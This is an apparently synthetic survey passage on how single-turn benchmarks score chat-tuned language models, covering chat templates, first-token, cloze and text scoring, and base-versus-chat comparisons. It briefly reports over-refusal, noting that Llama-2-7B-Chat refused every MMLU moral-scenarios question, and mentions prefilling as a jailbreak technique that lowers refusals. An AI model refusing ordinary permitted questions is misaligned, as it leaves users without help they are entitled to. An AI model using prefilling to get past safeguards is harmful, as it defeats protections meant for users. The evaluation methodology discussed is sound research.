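# How well context-free single-turn tests measure chat-tuned language models

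## What these evaluations are and what they are used to claim

A language model is a program that takes in text as small units called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers, academics and regulators measure these models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the output. One common kind that is cheap to run is the single-turn test, which sends the model one question and marks one reply. The test is also context-free if the question arrives without the earlier conversation, instructions from the company running the service, tools or information about the user that would accompany it in real use.

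People use the scores to compare models, often a raw model with the assistant built from it, and to predict how a model will behave once it is released to the public. Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that high benchmark scores serve as early evidence that a medical model is ready for the clinic.

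### Base models, chat-tuned models and templates

A base model is trained on a huge body of text and can do only one thing, which is continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained as an assistant, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

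That further training is called post-training, and a model that has had it is chat-tuned (papers also say "instruct" or "instruction-tuned"). Lambert divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies; preference tuning, which shifts whole replies towards what people prefer; and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as maths problems, where a program can check the answer. Post-training can change benchmark scores a lot. When the Allen Institute for AI updated its small open model OLMoE and changed little besides the post-training, the model's average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

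A chat-tuned model still works by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that the model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens. A chat template converts the conversation into this form, using a fixed pattern of markers to give each message a role (system, user or assistant) and usually to show where the message ends. If there is a system message, it comes first and holds the system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the model, such as today's date or a tone to adopt. The sequence normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without this marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

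Templates differ even between models that share a base. Hugging Face's guide shows two models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B, one of which uses instruction markers on both sides of the user's message, while the other uses a role label before every message. According to the guide, models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Some templates add text as well as markers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows in an appendix that the template for LLaDA-8B adds only markers, but the one for Dream-7B also inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant." A researcher who typed no system prompt would therefore still have tested Dream-7B with one.

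### One question as two strings

Suppose the test item asks which planet is nearest to the Sun. A base model has had no training in answering questions, so the tester gives it a pattern to continue. This is a few-shot prompt, one that shows solved examples before the question. With a single solved example, the complete string is:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of the air?
A. Oxygen
B. Nitrogen
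C. Argon
D. Carbon dioxide
Answer: B

Question: Which planet is nearest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

A letter is the obvious continuation. A zero-shot prompt would leave out the question about gas.

For a chat-tuned model with a typical template, the string begins with the system's turn, which contains the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." The user's turn comes next and contains the planet question with its four options. Each of these turns has a marker that opens it and a marker that closes it. The string ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model has to begin a reply in a conversation, and "The nearest planet is Mercury" is at least as natural a beginning as "C".

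The chat prompt also needs a place for the solved example. According to the manual page *Chat Templates*, the open-source testing program lm-evaluation-harness turns each example into an earlier exchange by default. The model then reads an invented conversation in which the user asked about gas, the assistant replied "B", and all its earlier answers were single letters. A tester can switch this off and keep the examples in one user message. Lambert also reprints a prompt format from the Tülu 3 project that has no examples and includes an instruction to reason concisely and then end with a set sentence containing the answer letter.

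A base model and a chat-tuned model cannot always be compared on identical prompts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model, produced gibberish when prompted in chat format, so the experimenters used plain prompts for it and chat format for the chat-tuned model. They acknowledge that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template.

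### Five steps from question to score

The planet question passes through five steps before it becomes part of a score.

1. The tester chooses the item, usually from a fixed list.
2. The tester wraps it in a prompt. Lambert warns that some formatting choices can take a model from 60% to near zero.
3. The tester samples a reply or reads probabilities. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the reply can change from run to run. Reading the probability of each option involves no writing by the model, and the result repeats almost exactly.
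4. The tester applies a scoring rule. This might be a search for the right letter in the reply, a program that runs the model's code, or a second language model acting as grader. First-token scoring takes the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply.
5. The tester averages over items.

Scores vary between repeat runs even when all five are held constant. Lambert reports that most post-training evaluations in the Olmo 3 project had standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points across runs, and that changing the prompt or sampling settings can shift scores further.

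### The test score and the quantity of interest

An average over items is an estimate of something. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what. For a model $f$, a set of test items $D_e$ with inputs $x_i$ and correct answers $y_i$, and an error measure $\ell$, the benchmark yields the average error

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

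which estimates the expected error $R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X),Y)]$ on new items of the same sort. The estimate is good if the items are independent of the model (the developer did not train on them, for instance), if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

"Of the same sort" is where the trouble lies for deployment. Let $Q$ be the distribution of test prompts and $P$ the distribution of prompts in use. The same weights $M$ then give two expected scores:

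$$\text{test} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_d(w(x))}\,[s(x,y)]$$

$$\text{use} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M_{d'}(w'(x))}\,[u(x,y)]$$

The evaluator draws a prompt $x$, wraps it with $w$, has the model produce an output $y$ under generation settings $d$, scores the output with $s$, and averages the scores. Every symbol except $M$ can change between the two lines.

| Term | In a context-free single-turn test | In use |
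|---|---|---|
| Prompts, $Q$ and $P$ | Isolated questions, usually complete and tidy | Everything in a conversation up to the latest user message |
| Wrapping, $w$ and $w'$ | The test's template, perhaps with examples and a format instruction | The deployer's system prompt, tools and retrieved documents |
| Generation, $d$ and $d'$ | One sampled reply, or the probabilities of the options | Replies sampled under the product's settings |
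| Scoring, $s$ and $u$ | A match with the answer key, or a grader's verdict | What the reply does for the user, or to them |

A bigger test does not reduce these differences. Kaur considers a safety benchmark with 520 prompts and no harmful replies. With 95% confidence, the harm rate on prompts like those is below 0.57%. The result gives no upper limit on the harm rate for deployment prompts unless the tester adds an assumption linking $P$ to $Q$, because the harmful replies could all occur on a kind of prompt that is rare in the test and common in use.

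Kaur also compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real users. On a similarity measure based on word frequencies, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real messages. The lower score is to be expected, because the real messages came from ordinary traffic, which attack prompts would not usually resemble. Checking whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks would require a large public collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of none.

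$P$ is also harder to pin down than $Q$, because what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, so two models in the same product will receive different prompts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that interface design and workflow also affect $P$, and warns that writing down a distribution does not make future use follow it. A defensible $P$ may be possible for a narrow workflow. For other uses, the paper recommends testing across plausible scenarios and making narrower claims.

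Raman and colleagues roughly estimate the gap for one medical case. They write deployment performance minus benchmark performance as a sum of contributions, one per assumption, and apply this to a randomised trial of language models as medical assistants. Models identified the patient's condition in 95% of cases from single prompts that doctors had written with full information. Accuracy fell to 83% with prompts written by patients, and to 64% in conversations of several turns. It was 34% when real users worked with the models in the trial. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to factors such as users making the final decision themselves, which no benchmark of model replies could measure. Those 30 points are a residual, so they also include any effects the earlier steps failed to reproduce, and the split between the earlier steps depends on the order in which the assumptions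 are relaxed. The estimates come from one trial, and Raman and colleagues do not expect them to carry over to others.

### Three claims that one score may have to support

Reasoning ability and harmlessness are constructs, meaning quantities that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the property its users say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies psychologists' two standard checks for construct validity to language models. Scores on different tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate that construct from others (discriminant validity).

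Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a feature of the inference from a score, not of the test itself. A benchmark supports some conclusions, given some assumptions, but not others. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, likewise argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. For chat-tuned models, it helps to distinguish three conclusions.

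One kind of claim is about what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Reliable success in an artificial test is good evidence of capability. Failure is weaker evidence, since a model may assign high probability to a correct answer such as "Mercury" and still be marked wrong for putting it in a sentence. To support this kind of claim, the test conditions must bring out the model's best performance but need not resemble deployment.

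*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls what a model tends to do a propensity. Examples include risk aversion and giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) built benchmarks for four propensities and found that systems with similar capabilities differed predictably in task performance because their propensities differed. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* proposes using system prompts to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3 for each propensity. If system prompts can do this, a score measured under one prompt describes the model under that prompt, and applying it to other prompts requires further evidence.

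Claims about how often something will happen in use are the most demanding, because they need $P$, $w'$, $d'$ and $u$ all at once. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on more than the model. It also depends on how the tester elicits and samples replies, what kind of attacker the test assumes and what the scoring rule counts as harm. Whether the tester counts prompts or replies matters too, and the rate per reply is more relevant to use because users receive replies. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chat model, reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a stock refusal. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful replies, so a reader can work out the rate per prompt but not the rate per reply.

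### Why the weights alone do not determine behaviour

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn the gap into a short formal argument. They write

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $B$ is deployed behaviour, $M$ the model's weights, $S$ the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval, user interface, tools) and $C$ the context (who the users are, what the task is, who oversees it).

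In their example, two clinics use the same model for decision support. At one clinic, the system passes the question straight to the model and returns its first response. At the other, the scaffolding requires the model to collect the patient's history, current medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When someone asks about a drug interaction, the direct system answers the question as it stands, while the scaffolded one points out which patient information is missing and withholds an answer until it has it. The two systems behave differently, but their weights are identical, so any evaluation of the weights alone must return the same result for both. Such an evaluation therefore cannot identify $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

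The argument is sound and needs few assumptions. It shows that scaffolding and context can matter, but not how much. It also applies to single-turn tests, though slightly indirectly, because nobody ever tests $M$ alone. The template, the default system message and the format instruction are already a small $S$, and the test measures $f$ at that one point.

The size of scaffolding's effect can differ between models. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models under four scaffolds and had blinded coders rate the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how much the replies helped a user check them. A prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33. A tester therefore can't correct for scaffolding by adding the same constant to every model's score.

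For coding ability, however, the weights seem to matter most. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. In the 109 runs that each used a single disclosed model, the model accounted for 68% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 24% and the particular pairing for 7%. Most models appeared in only one scaffold, though, so the split between model and scaffold depends heavily on statistical assumptions. Pairings can still matter in individual cases. With one company's agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o scored one of its worst, 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds.

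Defenders of plain model tests reply that no other method scales or lets laboratories compare results. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparability is valuable, and propose to keep it by running every model under the same fixed set of scaffolds.

### How benchmark builders handle validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark builders attend to these issues. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for some conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. One expert coded each article on what it set out to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. On 46 articles that two experts coded, agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where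 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the percentages are best read as approximate.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions, or roughly 37% of all the benchmarks, were contested. "Harmlessness" is one example. Readily available data supplied all the items in 12.3% of articles and some of them in another 27.0%, while only 17.1% used any random sampling. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching against a key was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the figure most relevant to the distance between $Q$ and $P$.

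The review covers conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies release on their own. It also only counts how often benchmarks follow certain practices, and one with a vague definition and no error bars might still predict performance in deployment well. The low rate of statistical testing is the hardest to excuse, because without it even the modest claim that one model beats another on the test is poorly supported.

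Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon they want to measure, and measure it without also measuring something else, such as skill with an answer format. They should sample items that represent the task, state the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether test items have leaked into training data. They should also compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly for the test's validity. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They judge it generally valid for grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the score to claims about logical reasoning.

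## How an answer is turned into a score

To score the question about the planet nearest to the Sun, the tester needs a rule for deciding which option the model chose. First-token scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters. Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Text scoring lets the model write a reply and then extracts an answer from it. The same model can get very different scores on the same questions depending on the rule.

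### First-token scoring

If $x$ is the complete prompt, including the lettered options, the model's answer is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in\{A,B,C,D\}}P(a\mid x).$$

Testers often rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), which studies when a small model should hand a question to a larger one, uses the formula

$$p(c)=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(z_{c'})},$$

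where $z_c$ is the model's raw score for letter $c$ and the sum covers only the valid letters. The gap between the top two letters then serves as a measure of confidence. Rescaling doesn't change which letter wins, but it throws away how likely the model was to begin with a letter at all. A model that gives the letters 99% of its probability and a model that gives them 1% can end up with the same four numbers.

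### Cloze scoring

In the cloze form, the prompt contains the question without the options, and the tester tries each answer text in turn as the continuation. For an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$, the score is the log-probability

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_j\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

Each extra token can only lower this sum of log probabilities, so short answers have an advantage. Suppose a one-token answer has probability 0.1, and a three-token answer has probability 0.3 at each token. Their scores are −2.30 and −3.61, so the short answer ranks higher. If the tester divides each score by the answer's number of tokens, the long answer scores −1.20 and ranks higher instead.

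Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a standard for evaluating language models, compare four versions of the score for an answer $y$ to a question $q$:

- no correction: $\ln P(y\mid q)$
- per token: $\ln P(y\mid q)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y$
- per character: $\ln P(y\mid q)$ divided by the number of characters in $y$
- relative to the answer's own likelihood: $\ln\big(P(y\mid q)/P(y\mid u)\big)$, where $u$ is just the word "Answer:"

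The last version corrects for unusual wording, since "Whirlpool bath" is less likely than "Bathtub" whatever the question. Gu and colleagues tried all four versions on ten benchmarks and chose one for each benchmark. Sometimes a correction helps for an irrelevant reason. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, dividing by the number of characters slightly raised some models' scores because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

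### Text scoring

Here the model writes a reply $r$, and an extractor $g$ turns the reply into an answer, $\hat a=g(r)$. The simplest extractor matches patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Another option is a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled replies. A language-model grader judges the reply using the question and, usually, the correct answer.

Text scoring can also record that the model refused or rejected every option, if the extractor has a category for this. The two probability rules always return one of the listed answers.

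### Which rule suits a base model

A weak base model may assign a high probability to "iron" as the main material of the Earth's core and still fail to pick the right letter from a list. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using both lettered options and the cloze form, and included five solved examples in each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored near chance with lettered options but above chance in cloze form. Llama-3 70B scored 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% in cloze form.

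A model can become able to answer lettered questions partway through training. OLMo-1.7-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, stayed near chance on lettered questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school and professional subjects, until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Its cloze scores were informative well before that.

OLMES therefore runs both forms and keeps the better score. This is a sensible way to compare base models of very different strength, but two models in the same column may have done different tasks. First-token scoring works for the stronger models because the solved examples lead them to continue with a letter.

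The cloze form has a further weakness that affects any model, because some questions make no sense without the options. In *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, Borchmann (2025) gives the example of a question asking which item has the greatest mass, with "puppy" as one option. "Puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant. Borchmann classed 31% of ARC-Challenge questions as hard to answer without seeing the options. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 64% to 93% when the prompt showed them.

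Published scores have often used the same benchmark name for both forms. Meta reported 78.6% on ARC-Challenge for Llama-3 8B using lettered options, while Hugging Face's public leaderboard gave the same model about 60% using the cloze form. Borchmann reran the tests both ways to infer which form developers had used, and concluded that several, including Meta, had switched to showing the model the options without announcing it.

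### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Chat-tuned models cause a different problem for first-token scoring, because they often begin with something other than a letter. Imagine that a small chat-tuned model reads the planet question and assigns these probabilities to its first token:

| First token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.930 | – |
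| "The" | 0.045 | – |
| All other non-letters | 0.005 | – |
| A (Venus) | 0.004 | 20% |
| B (Mars) | 0.003 | 15% |
| C (Mercury) | 0.011 | 55% |
| D (Earth) | 0.002 | 10% |

First-token scoring picks C and marks the model correct. When the tester lets the model write a reply, it writes "Sure! The planet nearest to the Sun is A. Venus." Text scoring picks A and marks it wrong. The letter probabilities describe only replies that begin with an answer letter, and just 2% of this model's replies do. If the answer key listed A instead, first-token scoring would mark the model wrong even though its written answer matched the key.

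The numbers in the table are invented, but real models can have similarly lopsided probabilities for the opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the chat-tuned version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on grade-school maths problems, while the base model spread its probability more widely. Forcing the chat-tuned model to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it solved the problem, so the opening was a matter of style and carried little information about the answer.

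Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two rules disagree. They tested six chat-tuned models: three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, which turns American opinion surveys into multiple-choice prompts. Wang and colleagues kept 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and asked each one ten times with the options in a different order. They used four instructions:

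- low constraint: select one of the options
- medium constraint: select one and give only a single letter
- high constraint: select one and start the answer with a single letter
- example template: select one, following a dummy example that ends in "Answer: C"

A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies classified the written OpinionQA answers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 55% for simple string matching.

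On OpinionQA, the mismatch rate was 66.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70B version. Stricter instructions reduced it for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Refusals explained part of the mismatch, since the 7B model declined to answer more than half of the questions. But a considerable share of the mismatch was unrelated to safety.

With the example template, first-token scoring had Llama-2-70B-Chat choosing C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the high-constraint instruction. The C in the dummy example had raised the first-token probability of C. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing the C with "A/B/C" moved both measures towards A and B. For opinion questions, which have no correct answer to demonstrate, an example like this can create the opinion that the test then reports.

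Wang and colleagues used the medium-constraint instruction on MMLU. The last row below comes from a follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which added Gemma 7B.

| Chat-tuned model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy by text | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
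| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8 | 30.2 |

The accuracy gap is always much smaller than the mismatch rate, because some mismatches swap one wrong answer for another and others cancel out. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the two rules disagreed on 15.1% of questions, but the accuracies differed by only 0.8 points. That difference is acceptable for an average score, but the mismatches matter to anyone who wants to know which answer the model gives to a particular question. They also matter on opinion surveys, which have no answer key and therefore no accuracy score in which mismatches could cancel out.

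Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it failed the whole subject under text scoring, while first-token scoring still assigned it answers. The text score accurately reflects the refusals a user would have received, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows about the subject. The extractor may also add some variation, since the follow-up paper gives the same model a text accuracy of 43.1 instead of 41.0, with an identical first-token score.

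Gemma 7B's 20-point gap arose because the model usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter was the third token. *Look at the Text* also scored that third token, which gave slightly more stable answers than the first token but less stable ones than the written text. With the options shuffled, Gemma's answers had an entropy (a measure of inconsistency, where 0 means always the same answer) of 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which usually starts with a letter, both figures were 0.52.

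### Whether the problem persists in newer models

These models are old, but many of the 2024 generation also did not simply answer with a letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked whether the most likely first token was a valid letter. On MMLU, it was for 85.9% of questions with Qwen-2-7B, but for only 10.7% with Phi-4-14B and 9.5% with Llama-3.1-8B. Even a valid letter may not be the model's answer, because "A" can be the first word of "A possible answer could be C".

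The proposed remedy is prefilling, which means writing the start of the assistant's reply for it. When the reply began "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the most likely next token was an answer letter on 99.3% of MMLU questions for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only 41.2% for Phi-4-14B.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.1% on MMLU with ordinary first-token scoring and 68.4% with prefilling, so its letter probabilities were informative even though a letter was rarely its most likely first token. Gemma-2-9B went from 33.9% to 72.1%. A tester who sees only the ordinary score can't tell whether it understates a model's ability modestly, as with Llama, or greatly, as with Gemma. Asking the model to answer only with an option is less reliable than prefilling. It raised Gemma-2-9B to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B from 65.1% to 58.1%.

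Prefilling began as a way to attack models, because a model is less likely to refuse when its reply already starts with agreement. A score obtained with prefilling is therefore reasonable evidence of what a model can do, but weak evidence of whether it would answer a user.

Larger models can score about the same whether the answer is taken as the first letter they generate or the letter with the highest probability. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, compared the two methods on 100 items. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% with the generated letter and 71.0% with the most probable one, and GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. But both methods depend on the first token, so the agreement shows that these models followed the format, not that a longer reply would have reached the same answer.

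First-token scoring suits reasoning models even less well, because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their first token begins the reasoning. Three papers from 2026 handle this differently. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* turns off the reasoning mode of its Qwen3 models. *Counting on Thinking* lets the model reason and reads the probabilities afterwards. *STEP* cuts the reasoning off after each step, adds a short request for the answer and reads the option probabilities there, which also shows how the model's preference changes as it reasons. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning is closer to normal use. A score with reasoning turned off is a fair measure of that mode, but it is weak evidence of how a product performs with reasoning on.

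Many providers don't reveal token probabilities. Marcuzzo and colleagues could get them for only the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and not at all from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models they tested. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore scores open models by length-corrected log-probability and closed models by the text they write. Part of any difference in scores between open and closed models may come from the scoring rule.

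### Errors in reading the written answer

With text scoring, the difficulty lies in extracting the answer rather than in reading the first token. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested pattern matching on 36 chat-tuned models and 15 benchmarks. They told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer, then compared the pattern-matching results with the verdicts of a large language-model grader that could see the correct answer. That grader agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human judgements.

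On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and moved it down nearly 18 places in the ranking of 36. Only half a point came from replies with no readable final answer; the rest came from replies where the pattern found an answer but exact matching rejected it. The four Gemma-3 models' scores changed by at most 0.3 points. On maths problems, Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points, almost all because its replies didn't follow the required format. Such uneven errors change which model looks better, and in maths the choice of grader can also change the measured gap between a base model and its chat-tuned version.

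More elaborate patterns help, up to a point. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) applies twelve patterns, checks for words such as "not", and makes the model choose a letter if those steps fail, but it still describes extraction errors as common. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) relies mainly on GPT-4o mini to read the answer and uses five patterns as a fallback. One of them looks for a letter and a full stop at the start of a line, so on its own it would take A from a reply that began by repeating the options.

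*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a widely available script for multilingual maths problems that treats every full stop as a decimal point. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the script can read a correct answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, as 1. This makes the model appear worse at maths in German than it is.

Testers also disagree about how to score an unreadable answer. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts it as wrong, on the grounds that failing to follow the format partly reflects how well the model follows instructions in that language. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reply that format-following matters but should not affect a score for knowledge or reasoning. Their argument is stronger when the score is labelled as something like "mathematics". A separate figure for unreadable answers would preserve the information about format-following without mixing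 it into the subject score.

A language-model grader avoids most of these errors but requires more computation. To reduce this, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a classifier with 210 million parameters. It matched the reference verdicts on 98.5% of MMLU replies, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching and 98.6% for a general-purpose model nearly 70 times its size. The classifier was trained on verdicts from the same large grader that supplied the reference verdicts, so the comparison may slightly favor it.

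### Answer matching

A tester can also remove the options. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes a free answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, compared answer matching with other methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition-style maths questions. A program could check the free answers exactly, so its results served as a reliable standard. They measured each method's agreement with this standard using Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

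| Method | Agreement with the checked free answers |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Large language-model grader without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a small model | 0.97 |

The small matching model had 1.7 billion parameters, while the grader that was not given the correct answer had 671 billion. Checking whether two answers mean the same thing is usually much easier than solving the problem.

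The scoring recorded which options the model picked, so the 0.26 for multiple choice doesn't measure how many items the test marked wrongly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but failed to produce the correct answer unaided. Choosing from a list is easier, and Chandak and colleagues show one reason why. They trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. A model that sees the question need not rely on clues in the options, but the test can't rule out that it does.

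On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20 points when models had to answer without multiple-choice options, and the rankings of several models changed. Users seldom supply four candidate answers, so the score without options is a better guide to how a model handles their questions.

Answer matching needs questions with one correct answer, so it doesn't suit tasks such as summarising or translating. Many multiple-choice questions are also too vague to answer without their options. Filtering these out removed more than half of the items and skewed the rest towards science and technology. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once.

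### The case for probability scoring

Despite these problems, probability scoring is still useful because it takes little compute, has no sampling noise and doesn't require extracting an answer from generated text. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses it to separate reasoning from the ability to follow a format, even on benchmarks designed for models to write out their reasoning. It may also be the only usable method for a base model that can't follow instructions.

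Probabilities can also reveal knowledge that prompting misses. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested 20 open models on simple facts about the physical and social world. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left. The sentence "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after this context than after a version in which Ali turns right. Both probabilities are for the same sentence, so the tester doesn't need to correct for its length or wording. Ivanova and colleagues also asked the models to rate each combination of context and sentence from 1 to 5, or to say which context fitted the sentence better. Probability scoring gave higher accuracy in nearly all cases. When asked for ratings, many models gave the same number whatever the item.

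That is good evidence for base models and weaker evidence for chat-tuned ones. Only six of the 20 models had any instruction or chat tuning, and Ivanova and colleagues left out models that required a chat template. A tester who wants the efficiency of first-token scoring for a chat-tuned model can check how often a letter is the most likely first token, as Cappelletti and colleagues did, and compare a sample of the scores with what the model writes.

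## Comparing the abilities of a base model and its chat-tuned version

A chat-tuned model sometimes scores lower than the base model it came from. Post-training may have removed some knowledge or skill, the prompt may suit the base model better, or the tester may have sampled or scored the two models' replies differently.

### Three ways to set up the comparison

A tester can compare a base model $B$ with its chat-tuned version $I$ by giving both exactly the same string, giving each the format that suits it best ($w_B$ and $w_I$), or training both briefly on the task before testing them. Let $T(M)$ be model $M$ after this training, and let $S(M,w)$ be the score of $M$ when the tester wraps the questions with $w$.

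| Design | Score gap | What the gap measures | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical string | $S(I,w)-S(B,w)$ | How post-training changed the response to this exact text | The format is usually unfamiliar to one of the models |
| Own best format | $S(I,w_I)-S(B,w_B)$ | Which model does better when set up well | The tester may have found a better prompt for one model than for the other |
| Training both first | $S(T(I),w)-S(T(B),w)$ | Which model does better once both have practised the task | The training removes some of what post-training added, and the result can depend on the training data |

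Simple arithmetic connects the own-format gap to the identical-string gap:

$$S(I,w_I)-S(B,w_B)=\big[S(I,w_B)-S(B,w_B)\big]+\big[S(I,w_I)-S(I,w_B)\big].$$

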